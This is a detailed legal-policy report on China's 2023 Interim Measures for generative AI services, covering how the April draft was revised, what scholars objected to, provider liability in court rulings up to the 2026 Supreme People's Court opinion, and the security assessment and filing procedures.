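# China's 2023 Interim Measures for Generative AI Services in Chinese Legal Research

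## What are the Interim Measures, and what changed from the April 2023 draft?

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Measures) are China's first binding rules specifically for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, audio, video and similar content. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other central agencies on 10 July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Their 24 articles cover the content these services may produce, the data used to train the models, the handling of users' information, and official supervision and penalties.

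The CAC published the April draft alone, but six other agencies co-signed the final Measures: the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), which plans the economy; the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, and public security; and the National Radio and Television Administration. The decree that opens the official text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (国家网信办 [CAC], 2023), lists the NDRC directly after the CAC. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) treats signature order as a partial measure of bureaucratic influence, and takes the NDRC's second place as a sign that economic planners were gaining influence relative to the CAC, which is known mainly for content control.

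### Legal rank and the word "interim"

Under Chinese law, the Measures are departmental rules, which central ministries and agencies issue on their own authority. They rank below the administrative regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet, which in turn rank below the statutes of the National People's Congress and its standing committee. English-language commentators often call the Measures "administrative regulations", which places them one tier too high.

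Rules of this rank are based on higher law, and Article 1 cites four statutes, which cover cybersecurity, data security, personal information protection, and scientific and technological progress. The April draft did not cite the last of these, as a side-by-side table by the law firm Zhong Lun shows (Cai (2023), in *新法速递 |《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿*). Its addition means the Measures now rest partly on a statute meant to promote technology. The drafters also added protecting national security and the public interest to the purposes stated in Article 1.

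The final version also added "Interim" to the title. Zou and Zhang (2025), in *Navigating China's regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models*, explain that Chinese lawmakers use interim rules to try out an approach before committing it to higher-level law, and that the word implies a temporary instrument. Interim rules are attractive because they can be made quickly. The final text came three months after the published draft, while a statute can take the National People's Congress several years. The drawback, in Zou and Zhang's account, can be a patchwork of overlapping instruments.

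### Who studies the Measures, and how scholars reach the regulator

Much of the Chinese legal research on the Measures comes from university law faculties and state research bodies. A 2024 symposium on a future AI statute, 杨, 张 and colleagues (2024), in *人工智能法*, gives a fair picture of the field. Its contributors were Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, colleagues from four other universities, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and a researcher from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is affiliated with the industry ministry. Some of these researchers also draft law. A research group at the Academy of Social Sciences published a complete model AI law in August 2023, available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Law firms and academics writing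 in newspapers publish the fastest commentary, usually within days of a new text.

Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, studied two earlier CAC rules, on recommendation algorithms and on "deep synthesis" (AI-made or AI-altered media). The study found that the CAC has long experience controlling online content but limited in-house knowledge of the technical and legal details of AI, so it consults outside experts widely. More than a hundred experts may contribute to a single regulation through informal exchanges, workshops and commissioned reports, and some of them write parts of the text. Most of this happens in private. Which experts are consulted depends partly on which CAC bureau drafts the regulation, since bureau heads bring their own networks. Sheehan infers that the Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau drafted the generative AI rules, whereas the Bureau of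 Cyber Rule of Law apparently drafted the two earlier sets.

### From draft to final text

The CAC released the draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, according to Zhong Lun's note to clients, *要点解析丨《生成式人工智能服务管理办法(征求意见稿)》(双语)* (2023). A CAC executive meeting approved the Measures on 23 May. The other six agencies gave their consent, the order is dated 10 July, and the text became public on 13 July, according to lawyers at the firm Han Kun (段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展*). Outsiders could follow little of this. On 23 June, a month after the CAC meeting had approved the Measures, Sun and Zeng (2023) wrote in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation* that it was now the CAC's turn to consider the comments.

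Few clauses came through untouched. Han Kun also published a marked-up comparison, 汉坤律师事务所's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), in which deletions and insertions run through nearly every article. The main changes are these:

| Subject | Draft (April 2023) | Final text (July 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: developing or using generative AI products to serve the public in China | Art. 2: generative AI services to the public in China; research, development and use without such a service are exempt |
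| Accuracy of output | Art. 4(4): generated content must be "true and accurate" | Art. 4(5): "effective measures" to improve accuracy and reliability, in light of the type of service |
| Training-data quality | Art. 7(4): providers must be able to guarantee truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Art. 7(4): "effective measures" to raise quality and strengthen the same four properties |
| Real names | Art. 9: providers must require users' real identity information, under the Cybersecurity Law | No such clause |
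| Profiling | Art. 11: no profiling of users from their inputs and usage | No such ban; Art. 11 forbids collecting unnecessary personal information |
| Retraining | Art. 15: within three months, retrain or otherwise stop non-compliant content from recurring | Art. 14: correct the problem by measures such as retraining; no deadline |
| Security assessment | Art. 6: every service, before it opens to the public | Art. 17: only services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity |
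| Penalties where other laws are silent | Art. 20: warning, public criticism, order to correct; in serious cases suspension or termination, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Art. 21: warning, public criticism, order to correct; in serious cases suspension |
| Services from abroad | No separate clause | Art. 20: the CAC notifies the relevant bodies to take technical and other measures against non-compliant services |

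The exemption in Article 2 covers companies, universities, research institutes, industry associations and public cultural bodies, as long as they do not offer a generative AI service to the mainland public. 段 and colleagues say it relieved developers of much of the compliance burden during research and reassured firms that wanted to use such tools internally. Commentators disagree about how much the exemption narrowed the rules. Zou and Zhang describe the draft as reaching beyond public-facing services. Sun and Zeng had argued in June that a widely circulated English translation was misleading on this point, and that the Chinese wording already applied only to services offered to the public. The grammar of the draft's Article 2 favours their reading, in which case the exemption mainly clarified the scope of the rules rather than removing obligations.

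Neither version defines "the public", so the scope remains partly unclear. The Measures plainly don't cover a company that runs a model for its own staff, but it is less clear whether they cover a supplier that sells access to business customers. Abiri and Huang (2023) point out in *A Red Flag?* that Chinese criminal and administrative law tends to define the public as a group with open membership, and counts companies as well as individuals. On that view, the Measures cover a service for businesses whenever its customers are not fixed in advance.

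The draft required developers to guarantee accuracy and data quality, while the final Measures require them to take "effective measures" to improve both. Carnegie Endowment calls the draft's standard "effectively impossible". Developers train on vast amounts of text from the open internet and cannot vouch for each statement in it. What counts as "effective measures" in practice depends on the rules on content and data. Article 4(1) still bans "false and harmful information" as one of the categories that laws and administrative regulations prohibit. The draft had banned false information outright, along with anything that might disrupt economic or social order.

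The final text may be less permissive about users' data than it looks. It dropped the draft's real-name clause, which Abiri and Huang call "a clear win" for technology companies and privacy advocates, but the Cybersecurity Law, which that clause cited, remains in force. In a second post, *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng infer that providers gained more freedom to profile users from what they type. The Measures do give them that freedom, but Article 9 still holds providers responsible as handlers of personal information, with the duties that the Personal Information Protection Law attaches to that role.

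The final Measures dropped the draft's three-month deadline for retraining but kept the duty itself, a point summaries often get wrong. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report to the authorities. Sun and Zeng list the stopping, removal and reporting but leave out the training. The drafters also changed the trigger from any output that fell short of the Measures to "illegal content", dropped the express aim of preventing the same output from appearing again, and added the reporting duty. In *财经三人谈:新规出台,如何推动生成式人工智能发展向上向善*, a newspaper commentary featuring three experts (李, 姚 and 欧, 2023), Li Aijun likened the revised article to a "safe harbour" for providers who act in time. That reading is generous, because the text of Article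 14 does not exempt providers from liability.

The security assessment clause changed in both scope and wording. The draft required providers to apply to the CAC for an assessment, whereas Article 17 of the Interim Measures requires them to "carry out" one in accordance with state provisions. Library of Congress' *China*, an early English summary, still describes an application. The translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) follows the Chinese text.

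### Penalties and new burdens

The removal of the draft's fine has attracted more attention than it deserves. In both versions, the authorities must first apply the penalties in existing statutes and can use the Measures' own sanctions only where those statutes provide none. The draft's fine was one of these fallback sanctions, and it applied only to providers who refused to correct a violation or whose case was serious. The maximum was 100,000 yuan, about 13,900 US dollars at the time.

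Fines under other laws remain and can be much higher. Article 66 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which Abiri and Huang quote, allows fines of up to one million yuan against a company that refuses to correct a violation, and between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan against the individuals responsible. Article 21 of the Measures also keeps public security penalties and criminal liability. A provider that mishandles personal data is therefore no safer than it would have been under the draft. The change benefits a provider that breaches only duties specific to the Measures, since it now risks suspension of its service but not a fine.

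The Interim Measures are less definite than the draft about who imposes penalties. The draft named the CAC's offices first and then "relevant competent departments", while Article 21 mentions only the departments. In January 2026, 盛, 刘 and 姚 (2026), researchers at the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute, found in *基于行政执法责任界分的生成式人工智能内容安全监管研究* that the duties of the police, the CAC and the industry ministry in supervising AI-generated content were still blurred and overlapping. Their institute belongs to one of the agencies concerned, so they have a stake in how these duties are divided, but the vagueness they criticize is visible in Article 21.

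The revision also added burdens. Article 4 now binds users of generative AI services as well as providers. Providers must sign service agreements with registered users, keep records when they act against users who break the law, and report those users to the authorities. However, Article 19 requires officials and assessors to keep confidential any trade secrets they learn during an inspection.

Article 20, on services from abroad, also has no counterpart in the draft, although Sun and Zeng thought the draft already covered any service that people in China could use. The new article added a method of enforcement. Chinese regulators can hardly suspend a company with no presence in the country, but they can have access to its service blocked. Sun and Zeng compare the article to Article 50 of the Cybersecurity Law, which deals with illegal information from overseas. They also connect it with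 the trade in foreign accounts. Sellers on the shopping site Taobao were offering ChatGPT logins soon after its launch, although OpenAI accepted no registrations from China.

Articles 3, 5 and 6 show the change in policy most clearly. Article 3 gives development and security equal weight and commits the state to inclusive and prudent regulation, which means tolerating new technology while guarding against its risks. Articles 5 and 6 encourage new applications, domestic chips and algorithms, shared computing power and the opening of public data for training. *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点* (川島, 2025), written for Japan's Research Institute of Economy, Trade and Industry, describes the whole revision as a sharp turn towards innovation. However, the draft's Article 3 had already supported home-grown algorithms and international cooperation. The final versions of these articles are also mostly encouragement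 and give no agency a budget or a deadline.

### The objections of spring 2023

Chinese scholars had criticised the draft on several grounds during its comment period and in the weeks around it. Abiri and Huang summarise keynote speeches about the draft, reported by the newspaper *Economic Information Daily* on 23 May 2023. The speakers wanted simpler identity checks, rules aimed at illegal uses, and less detailed requirements for training data and technical methods.

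Xu Ke, of the University of International Business and Economics, made the most fundamental criticism. He argued that the CAC was treating generative AI as a source of online information content and regulating it with the tools it uses for content. The same model may draft a contract, write software or answer a medical question, and its risks differ with each use, so rules built for online content would not achieve the regulator's aims. Xu wanted risk to be judged module by module instead. He also objected to security duties that cover the whole life of a model. He argued that providers can hardly establish the legality of all pre-training data, and that there is no direct link between a given piece of data and a given output, so controlling the data does not reliably control the output.

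Su Yu, of the People's Public Security University, counted six overlapping layers of protection in the draft:

- control of what the model produces;
- limits on the sources and content of its data;
- an extended responsibility of providers as content producers;
- user reports combined with active supervision;
- a broad duty to supply information;
- partial links to the existing rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis.

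He thought some of these layers duplicated others to varying degrees and would take effort without adding safety. He asked for separate treatment of computer code, distinctions among kinds of training data, and a definition of a lawful data source.

Other critics objected to individual clauses. Sun and Zeng report that seven Chinese scholars proposed that the CAC require an assessment only of services that actually have public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity, rather than of all services. Industry representatives and practising lawyers doubted that anyone could ensure the authenticity of synthetic data or data from the open internet. Wang Liming, a leading scholar of civil law, warned that strict liability for providers would hold the technology back. By contrast, Liu Yanhong, an influential professor of criminal law, stressed the danger of false and biased output at scale,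 and Abiri and Huang count her and her colleagues as broadly in favour of preventive supervision.

The final text addressed the narrow objections far better than the broad ones. Article 17 does what the seven scholars asked, almost in their terms. The final text also dropped the guarantee of data quality and the real-name clause. Xu's central point had less success. Article 9 gives providers the established legal role of "network information content producer", which ties generative AI more firmly to content law than the draft's looser phrase did. Articles 3 and 16 provide for supervision by type and grade of service, which is close to the scenario-based judgement he favoured, but they leave the grades to later rules. Article 7 still requires data from lawful sources.

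The final articles still contain all six of Su's layers, some in reduced form. The data duties are less strict, and the duty to supply information now arises during official inspections. The definition of generative AI no longer lists "code" among the outputs, though "and other content" could still cover it. The Measures do not define "lawful source".

### Can the scholars' influence be shown?

The CAC revised its text after public criticism, and several revisions match what critics had asked for. This doesn't prove that a particular scholar influenced a particular clause, and commentators are mostly careful not to claim that it does. Sun and Zeng write that significant changes "appear attributable" to feedback from companies and legal experts. The Carnegie Endowment reports that scholars held roundtables and published suggested amendments, and that the final text reflected many of these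 suggestions. It also reports that large technology companies, especially Baidu, quietly lobbied for similar changes. Because scholars and companies made similar requests, the final text alone cannot show which group influenced the CAC.

Other agencies may also have influenced the changes. According to Sheehan, the CAC usually circulates a revised draft among ministries after the public comments, and co-signing agencies can get their own clauses added. He thinks the market regulator probably obtained the anti-monopoly provision in the recommendation-algorithm rules this way. The NDRC had good reason to want the articles on innovation and computing power. The official explanation of the Measures, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, cites Xi Jinping's instruction at a Politburo meeting to value general AI and guard against its risks, the needs of a fast-moving technology, and the duty to implement existing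 statutes. It does not credit scholars or companies.

*Economic Information Daily* printed Xu and Su's criticisms on 23 May, the day the CAC's meeting approved the Measures, so the article came too late to influence that decision. Their arguments could have reached the drafters earlier, through the speeches or in private consultation, or later, while the six other agencies were giving their consent.

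## What must providers do about content and training data?

Article 4 of the Measures limits what a generative AI service may produce, and Articles 7 and 8 govern the data used to train its model. Article 12 requires providers to label the output, and Article 14 requires them to act when they find illegal content. Some of these duties are prohibitions, while others require only "effective measures". Much of the legal argument is about that difference and about who is liable when the output harms someone.

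### The rules on output

Article 4(1) requires providers and users to uphold the socialist core values, an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, patriotism and the rule of law. It bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, damages the country's image, or promotes terrorism, extremism or ethnic hatred. It also bans violent and pornographic content and "false and harmful information". Abiri and Huang point out that these bans echo the Cybersecurity Law and the CAC's earlier rules on online content.

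Under the rest of Article 4, providers must take effective measures against discrimination at every stage, from designing the algorithm to running the service. They must respect intellectual property and trade secrets, and may not use their data or platforms to compete unfairly. They may not infringe anyone's rights to portrait, reputation, honour, privacy or personal information. Article 4(5) calls for effective measures to make the service more transparent and its output more accurate and reliable.

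On labelling, Article 12 refers to the 2022 deep synthesis rules, which require an unobtrusive mark on generated content and a conspicuous one where the content might confuse or mislead the public. Yao and Li, cited by Zou and Zhang, objected that a broad reading of "confuse or mislead" could cover everyday uses. In March 2025, the CAC and three other agencies issued more detailed rules, the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated and Synthetic Content, which took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put visible or audible labels on the kinds of content that the deep synthesis rules identify as likely to mislead. They must also write an implicit label into the file's metadata, and platforms that distribute the file must check for that label. The law firm Merits & Tree (2026), in its digest *人工智能月刊*, lists a February 2026 crackdown by the internet regulator on false information spread without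 AI labels.

Once a provider "discovers" illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop and remove that content, correct the problem and report it. The provider must also warn, restrict or cut off any user who is breaking the law through the service. Many discoveries will presumably come from outside the company, because Article 15 requires every provider to run an accessible complaints channel and publish its response times.

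### The rules on training data

Article 7 covers initial training and later fine-tuning. Providers must use data and base models from lawful sources, so a company that builds on someone else's model has to consider where that model came from. Providers may not infringe intellectual property rights, and they need consent or another legal basis to use personal information. They must also take effective measures to improve the quality of the data.

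Providers cannot tell from the intellectual property clause in Article 7 whether they need a licence to train on copyrighted works, because Chinese law has not settled whether training without permission infringes copyright. The Supreme People's Court avoided the question in its September 2026 opinion on how courts should handle AI disputes. Li Jian, head of the court's intellectual property division, said that views had differed widely during the drafting, as China Youth Daily (2026) reported in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件*. Until a rule is possible, the drafters plan to guide lower courts through reference cases and answers to judges' questions. *论生成式人工智能的法律风险与治理路径*, an article in a journal of the Beijing Institute of Technology, argues for wider fair use of publicly available works and personal data because a model's performance depends on the size and quality of its training set.

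Under the court's opinion, training a model on personal information that is already lawfully public is generally not an infringement, as long as the use stays within a reasonable scope and the person has not expressly refused. Uses that seriously affect a person's rights still need consent. According to *技术不是“免责牌”,人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (People's Court Daily, 2026), judges assessing "reasonable scope" should consider whether the model needs the data for its function, how sensitive the data is, and what use the person could have expected when making it public.

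Article 8 covers annotation, which means attaching labels or ratings to data so that a model can learn from them. Providers must write clear and workable annotation rules, check samples for accuracy, assess overall quality, and train and supervise the annotators. Cheng Xiao (2026), a professor at Tsinghua University, explains these requirements in *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* by noting that annotation leaves the original data unchanged but alters its meaning and use, so an annotator's errors or prejudices can end up in the model's answers.

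### Does "effective measures" mean effort or success?

Generative models can produce plausible but false text, known as hallucinations. Sun and Zeng read the final Measures as imposing a duty of conduct, under which a provider complies by taking suitable steps against these errors and a wrong answer does not by itself prove a breach. Abiri and Huang instead call the regime "outcome-based". They argue that Chinese law usually judges whether a measure is "effective" by its results, and that the Measures contain no exemption for a provider that took sufficient care.

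Their evidence for this is thin. They cite only the noise pollution law, which tells anyone who emits noise to take effective measures to prevent and reduce it, and the sentence they quote does not mention results. They also paraphrase Article 4 as requiring effective measures to "guarantee" truthful output, but the Chinese verb is 提高, which means to raise or improve. The drafters had removed the April draft's guarantee of data quality, and reading a guarantee back into the text would undo that change.

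Abiri and Huang's reading fits other clauses much better. Article 4(1) flatly forbids generating banned content, Article 4(4) forbids infringing other people's rights, and Article 7(2) forbids infringing intellectual property. None of these clauses mentions measures. Under this wording, a provider whose model writes a separatist tract has breached Article 4(1), however good its filters were. A factual mistake falls under the softer Article 4(5) unless it is also harmful.

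A Chinese court has since ruled on such a mistake. In June 2025 a user asked an AI app about university admissions and received a wrong campus address. When challenged, the app repeated the error, "promised" to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user did so, but the court dismissed the claim and neither side appealed, according to Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG. She dates the ruling to January 2026, but *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates it to December 2025. The latter reports that the court found the company had met its duty of care by using accuracy measures common in the industry and by warning users that answers might be wrong.

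That ruling supports Sun and Zeng, since the answer was plainly false and the provider still won. Cheng reaches the same result from general tort law, arguing that liability for AI output depends on fault. The duties in the Measures must therefore concern conduct, and a provider that fulfilled them is not in breach merely because an error got through. But these arguments are about compensation and do not bind the CAC when it enforces the flat ban in Article 4(1). There, Abiri and Huang may well be right that a company facing sanctions for a single bad output will filter heavily.

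### Why Article 9 is contested

The term "network information content producer" in Article 9 comes from the CAC's 2019 Provisions on the Governance of the Online Information Content Ecosystem, which distinguish between producers (who make, copy or publish content), platforms (which carry it) and users. Producers are directly liable for unlawful content, while a service that carries other people's content has traditionally been liable only if it knew, or should have known, that the content was infringing. The deep synthesis rules kept a similar division and gave AI services duties much like those of a platform.

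Article 9 of the Measures treats a provider as a producer, and Article 14 also requires it to take down illegal content and police its users, as a platform would. Yao and Li argue that this double burden is too heavy and will hold back the industry. Xu, in another 2023 article that Zou and Zhang cite, objects that earlier rules had kept the two roles apart. Sun and Zeng doubt that the producer label fits, because generation starts with the user's prompt and the provider's link to the result is less direct than an author's. They also note that a provider remains responsible whatever its service agreement with users says.

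Zou and Zhang defend the rule, arguing that generative AI merges production, delivery and use, so the old categories are no longer clearly distinct. They add that prompts affect the output, but pre-training and fine-tuning also affect it directly, and the provider controls both.

This is a good answer for a company that trained its own model, but a weaker one for a company that rents a model through an API and had no part in training it. Article 22 counts both as providers. Zou and Zhang want the law to treat the two differently. They would give developers of foundation models more room to experiment and scrutinise the applications built on those models more strictly, although their own argument about training supports the opposite. They also propose safe harbours, which would exempt providers from liability if they meet set conditions.

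### Who compensates the victim?

The Measures set out what the authorities can do to a provider but not when an injured person can claim damages. Zou and Zhang list the gaps, including how to assess damages and who must prove what. Private-law scholars have tried to fill these gaps using the Civil Code, and their first disagreement is over whether liability should depend on fault.

Wang Liming, who was known to oppose strict liability by 2023, proposed borrowing from medical law. According to Abiri and Huang, he argued that a provider's liability should shrink or disappear where the state of the technology made a flaw unavoidable, much as the law makes allowances for doctors. He also wanted courts to distinguish false answers that a platform generates at scale from those that a user maliciously provokes. Others favour stricter rules than ordinary fault liability. Xu Wei (2025), of the Shanghai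 University of Political Science and Law, notes in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* that one expert draft of an AI statute presumes the provider's fault, and another does so only for critical AI systems. He cites his own earlier work as an argument for liability without fault.

Yang Xianbin (2024), in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制*, argues that a provider has a duty to keep its service safe, which includes reviewing content, because it both produces content and manages a platform. A breach normally leads to supplementary liability, meaning the provider pays a share that reflects its failing and can then recover the money from the main wrongdoer. If the provider knew or should have known of the harm, it becomes jointly liable and may owe punitive damages. Yang would also bar recovery in some cases where illegal sources or inputs led to the harmful content and a user then spread it.

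### The Guangzhou ruling and the safe harbour

The Guangzhou Internet Court applied the Measures directly in a private-law case, (2024) Yue 0192 Min Chu 113. It held an AI service provider liable for copyright infringement because the service had produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese television superhero. Xiong Qi (2025), of Huazhong University of Science and Technology, quotes the court's reasoning in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*. The court found that the provider had fallen short of the Measures by not having an adequate complaints mechanism, not warning users of the risks, and not labelling its output conspicuously.

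Article 15 requires the complaints mechanism, and Article 12 requires the label. No article specifically requires the warning. The closest provisions are the general duty to respect intellectual property in Article 4(3) and the duty in Article 10 to guide users towards lawful use. None of the three failings falls under Article 7, which covers training data. The standard of care in the case thus came mainly from rules about how a provider runs its service. The lack of a complaints mechanism or label did not cause the model to draw Ultraman, so these failings are better evidence of general carelessness than of what went wrong. The court told the provider to go further and filter keywords so that the service would stop producing pictures substantially similar to the originals.

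The provider had to pay 10,000 yuan, including the claimant's costs. Xu Wei thinks even this small sum may have been partly punitive if the service produced only a few such pictures.

Xiong objects to the ruling's use of the Measures. Article 9 takes its producer label from rules based on public-law statutes such as the Cybersecurity Law, and he argues that courts cannot use such rules to decide who infringes copyright. They should look instead at what the provider did. It did not store the picture beforehand or push it to anyone, it could not determine what the output would contain, and the user made the result public. Xiong therefore treats the provider as a network service and applies existing safe-harbour rules by analogy, especially those for hosting and search services. In his view, a provider should have to act in advance only if it steered users towards infringing prompts. After a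 valid notice, it must take necessary measures, which can include changing the model's parameters if a particular prompt reliably reproduces an infringing work.

He argues that, historically, other legal systems have mostly extended old categories to cover new services. American courts applied the rules for hosting to file sharing and video platforms, and the EU's 2019 copyright directive added duties for large sharing platforms within the same broad category. He adds that heavy filtering duties would fall hardest on small companies.

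A Hangzhou court had already taken a position closer to Xiong's in another copyright case. It held that a platform has no general duty to review prompts in advance and is liable only if it was at fault, and the appeal court upheld the decision. Under the test, which Cheng quotes, a court should weigh the nature of the service, the state of the technology, the cost and feasibility of safer designs, the effect of available measures, and the impact of liability on the industry. A provider is not at fault if it took measures that matched the technology of the time and still could not prevent the harm. According to Xiong, though, both courts found the platforms' precautions inadequate, so the Hangzhou platform was still liable despite the difference in theory.

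Cheng rejects the safe harbour for reputation cases. He argues that the output is the provider's own act because its choices about data, annotation and algorithms shape every answer. The notice rule, in his view, protects only those who pass on other people's content. He bases this on the provider's technical control and on duties such as those in Articles 4, 7, 8 and 14, so his argument does not depend on Article 9. A breach of these duties counts as negligence without further proof. If the provider has met them, the court asks whether it could have prevented the error with the technology of the time.

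He then limits the liability. An answer about a person does not normally harm their reputation if only that person sees it. When the user has switched on web search, the provider resembles someone who republishes other people's reports. It has done enough if its answer links to a real source, but an invented link or quotation shows negligence.

### How much should a provider pay?

Xu Wei concludes that damages awards against providers should usually be low. A provider is at most negligent when it generates the content, for example because it broke Article 7 or 8, and a private chat reaches few people. If a user then spreads the content, the user should pay for that further harm. A court also can't easily work out what one infringing answer added to a company's profits, so it will have to estimate. Xu suggests that providers send a correction rather than an apology to users who saw the false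 statement, where their records allow it.

He admits that this position has a drawback. Generative AI causes what he calls "large-scale micro-infringement", in which many people each suffer a small loss and few of them sue. Damages alone will then not push providers to improve, so he concludes that administrative liability must do so. The Measures are poorly suited to this because they omit the fine that was in the draft, which leaves a regulator few options between a warning and a shutdown unless another statute applies.

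### The Supreme People's Court's 2026 opinion

The Supreme People's Court issued its opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. In *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the court's press office describes the opinion as the first set of adjudication rules on AI from a national supreme court. The opinion has 24 articles and draws on existing statutes, because China still has no general AI law.

The opinion largely adopts Wang Liming's position on fault. People's Court Daily (2026) reports in *以人为本智能向善* that liability for harm caused with AI depends on fault unless a statute expressly provides for strict liability or presumes fault. The exception matters for personal data because Article 9 of the Measures gives providers the duties of a personal information processor. Zhu Xiaofeng (2026) argues in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* that courts should presume fault when such a processor generates false information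 about someone.

The opinion also applies the Civil Code's notice rule by analogy, which is close to what Xiong proposed and contrary to Cheng's view. When a model's output infringes someone's reputation or privacy, the provider is liable if it fails to act promptly after that person notifies it. A user who provoked the output with malicious prompts is liable, and the provider shares liability if it ignores a notice to stop the output or block the prompts. The drafters justified this by saying that AI infringement closely resembles older forms of online infringement.

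A provider can be liable even before it receives a notice, because the general fault rule applies alongside the rule on notice. A court could therefore follow the Guangzhou decision and find a provider negligent for ignoring its duties under the Measures. Cheng himself describes a comparable compromise in German law. In 2013 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held Google responsible in principle for its automatic search suggestions, but normally only after it had failed to review a suggestion that someone had complained about.

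False output can lead to liability. People's Court Daily contrasts the Hangzhou campus case with one in which a court held a provider liable after its model invented criminal charges against someone. The contrast fits the text of the Measures, since Article 4(4) protects reputation and a wrong address doesn't damage anyone's reputation.

For copyright, the opinion rules out the defence that a machine made the content. Courts must match responsibility to each party's control over the output, considering who supplied the training data, what precautions the parties took and who profited. The opinion also answers part of Zou and Zhang's question about proof. The copyright owner must show that the service produced the content and that the content is substantially similar to the original work. A developer that denies infringement must then prove where its training data came from and how it trained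 and ran the model, which will be hard if it kept no records of its sources.

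## Which services need a security assessment, and what does it involve?

Article 17 requires providers of generative AI services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the CAC. All providers must follow the rules on content and data, but only these providers have to show the authorities that they do.

### The test in Article 17

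Neither the Measures nor the earlier rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis, which use the same test, define the phrase. 解 and 赵 (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, trace its history in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*. A version of it appeared in an October 2017 CAC rule on new technology in online news, and in November 2018 the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security issued separate provisions centred on it. Article 2 of the 2018 provisions comes closest to a definition. It lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, messaging groups, public accounts, short video, livestreaming, information sharing and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one). It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for expressing opinions or can mobilise people for particular activities.

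A chatbot does not fit this list well, since most of the listed services let users address one another and a chatbot answers one person at a time. 解 and 赵 still advised reading the test broadly, based on practice up to August 2023. They thought a service may meet it if its direct or indirect audience is open and unspecified, or if it has functions for commenting, messaging or posting. An open audience is also what makes a service "public", so on this reading few services under the Measures fall outside Article 17, and the final text narrowed the draft's assessment duty less than its wording suggests.

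### From "apply" to "carry out"

The draft required companies to apply to the CAC for a security assessment under the 2018 provisions, as Han Kun's marked-up comparison shows. This was awkward because, under those provisions, companies assess themselves and are responsible for the result. The final wording refers only to "relevant state provisions" without naming them, and no longer says the assessment must come before the service opens to the public.

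On paper, the assessment became the company's own responsibility, but 解 and 赵 warned that the vaguer reference might cover more than the 2018 provisions. They found three authorities running security assessments: the CAC, the police (who in practice receive the reports under the 2018 provisions) and the industry ministry. They could not yet say whether the three would merge, and no authority had issued detailed guidance for generative AI.

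### Three procedures with similar names

The Guangzhou government guide *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引* distinguishes three procedures that companies and commentators often confuse: algorithm filing, the filing of a generative AI service (commonly called "large model filing") and registration. The CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) confirms who handles the last two.

| | Algorithm filing | Service filing | Registration |
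|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | An algorithm behind an online service | A generative AI service | An application that directly calls a filed model, for example through an API |
| Handled by | The CAC's online filing system | Provincial CAC office, then the national CAC | Local CAC office |
| Safety paperwork | Self-assessment report on the algorithm | Security assessment report | No security assessment report |
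| Result | Filing number | Filing number | "Online number" (上线编号) |

Article 17 mentions only algorithm filing, a procedure taken from the recommendation-algorithm rules. Those rules give a provider ten working days after launch to file and the authorities thirty working days to process the filing. According to 解 and 赵, the process usually took two to three months in 2023 because officials often asked for corrections. The CAC runs the other two procedures "in accordance with" the Measures, but none of the Measures' articles describes either one.

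The Guangzhou guide distinguishes service filing from registration but gives the same steps for both, ending with the national CAC. The CAC's announcement, which is the better authority on this point, leaves registration to the CAC's local offices.

### The steps of a service filing

In the Guangzhou guide, a service filing runs as follows:

1. The company notifies the provincial CAC office and receives a filing form.
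2. It prepares its materials from the form and the list of assessment points.
3. It assesses the service internally, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits the materials and the accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office reviews the documents and runs its own safety tests. If the service passes, the office sends the file to the national CAC. If not, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model and tries again.
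6. The national CAC reviews the documents a second time and makes a technical evaluation. A service that passes receives a filing number, and one that fails has to start a new filing.

The materials include the security assessment report, the user agreement, the privacy policy, the rules for annotators, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions. The company must supply test accounts with and without its additional moderation, so officials can see what the model produces without it.

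### What the standards test

TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, provided the missing guidance on 29 February 2024 in TC260-003, a technical document on basic security requirements. Providers were to assess themselves against every clause and submit the report when filing. Three people had to sign a self-assessment: the company's legal representative, the head of the assessment and the person responsible for its legal part. A company that failed a clause could instead explain an equivalent measure or a plan to comply.

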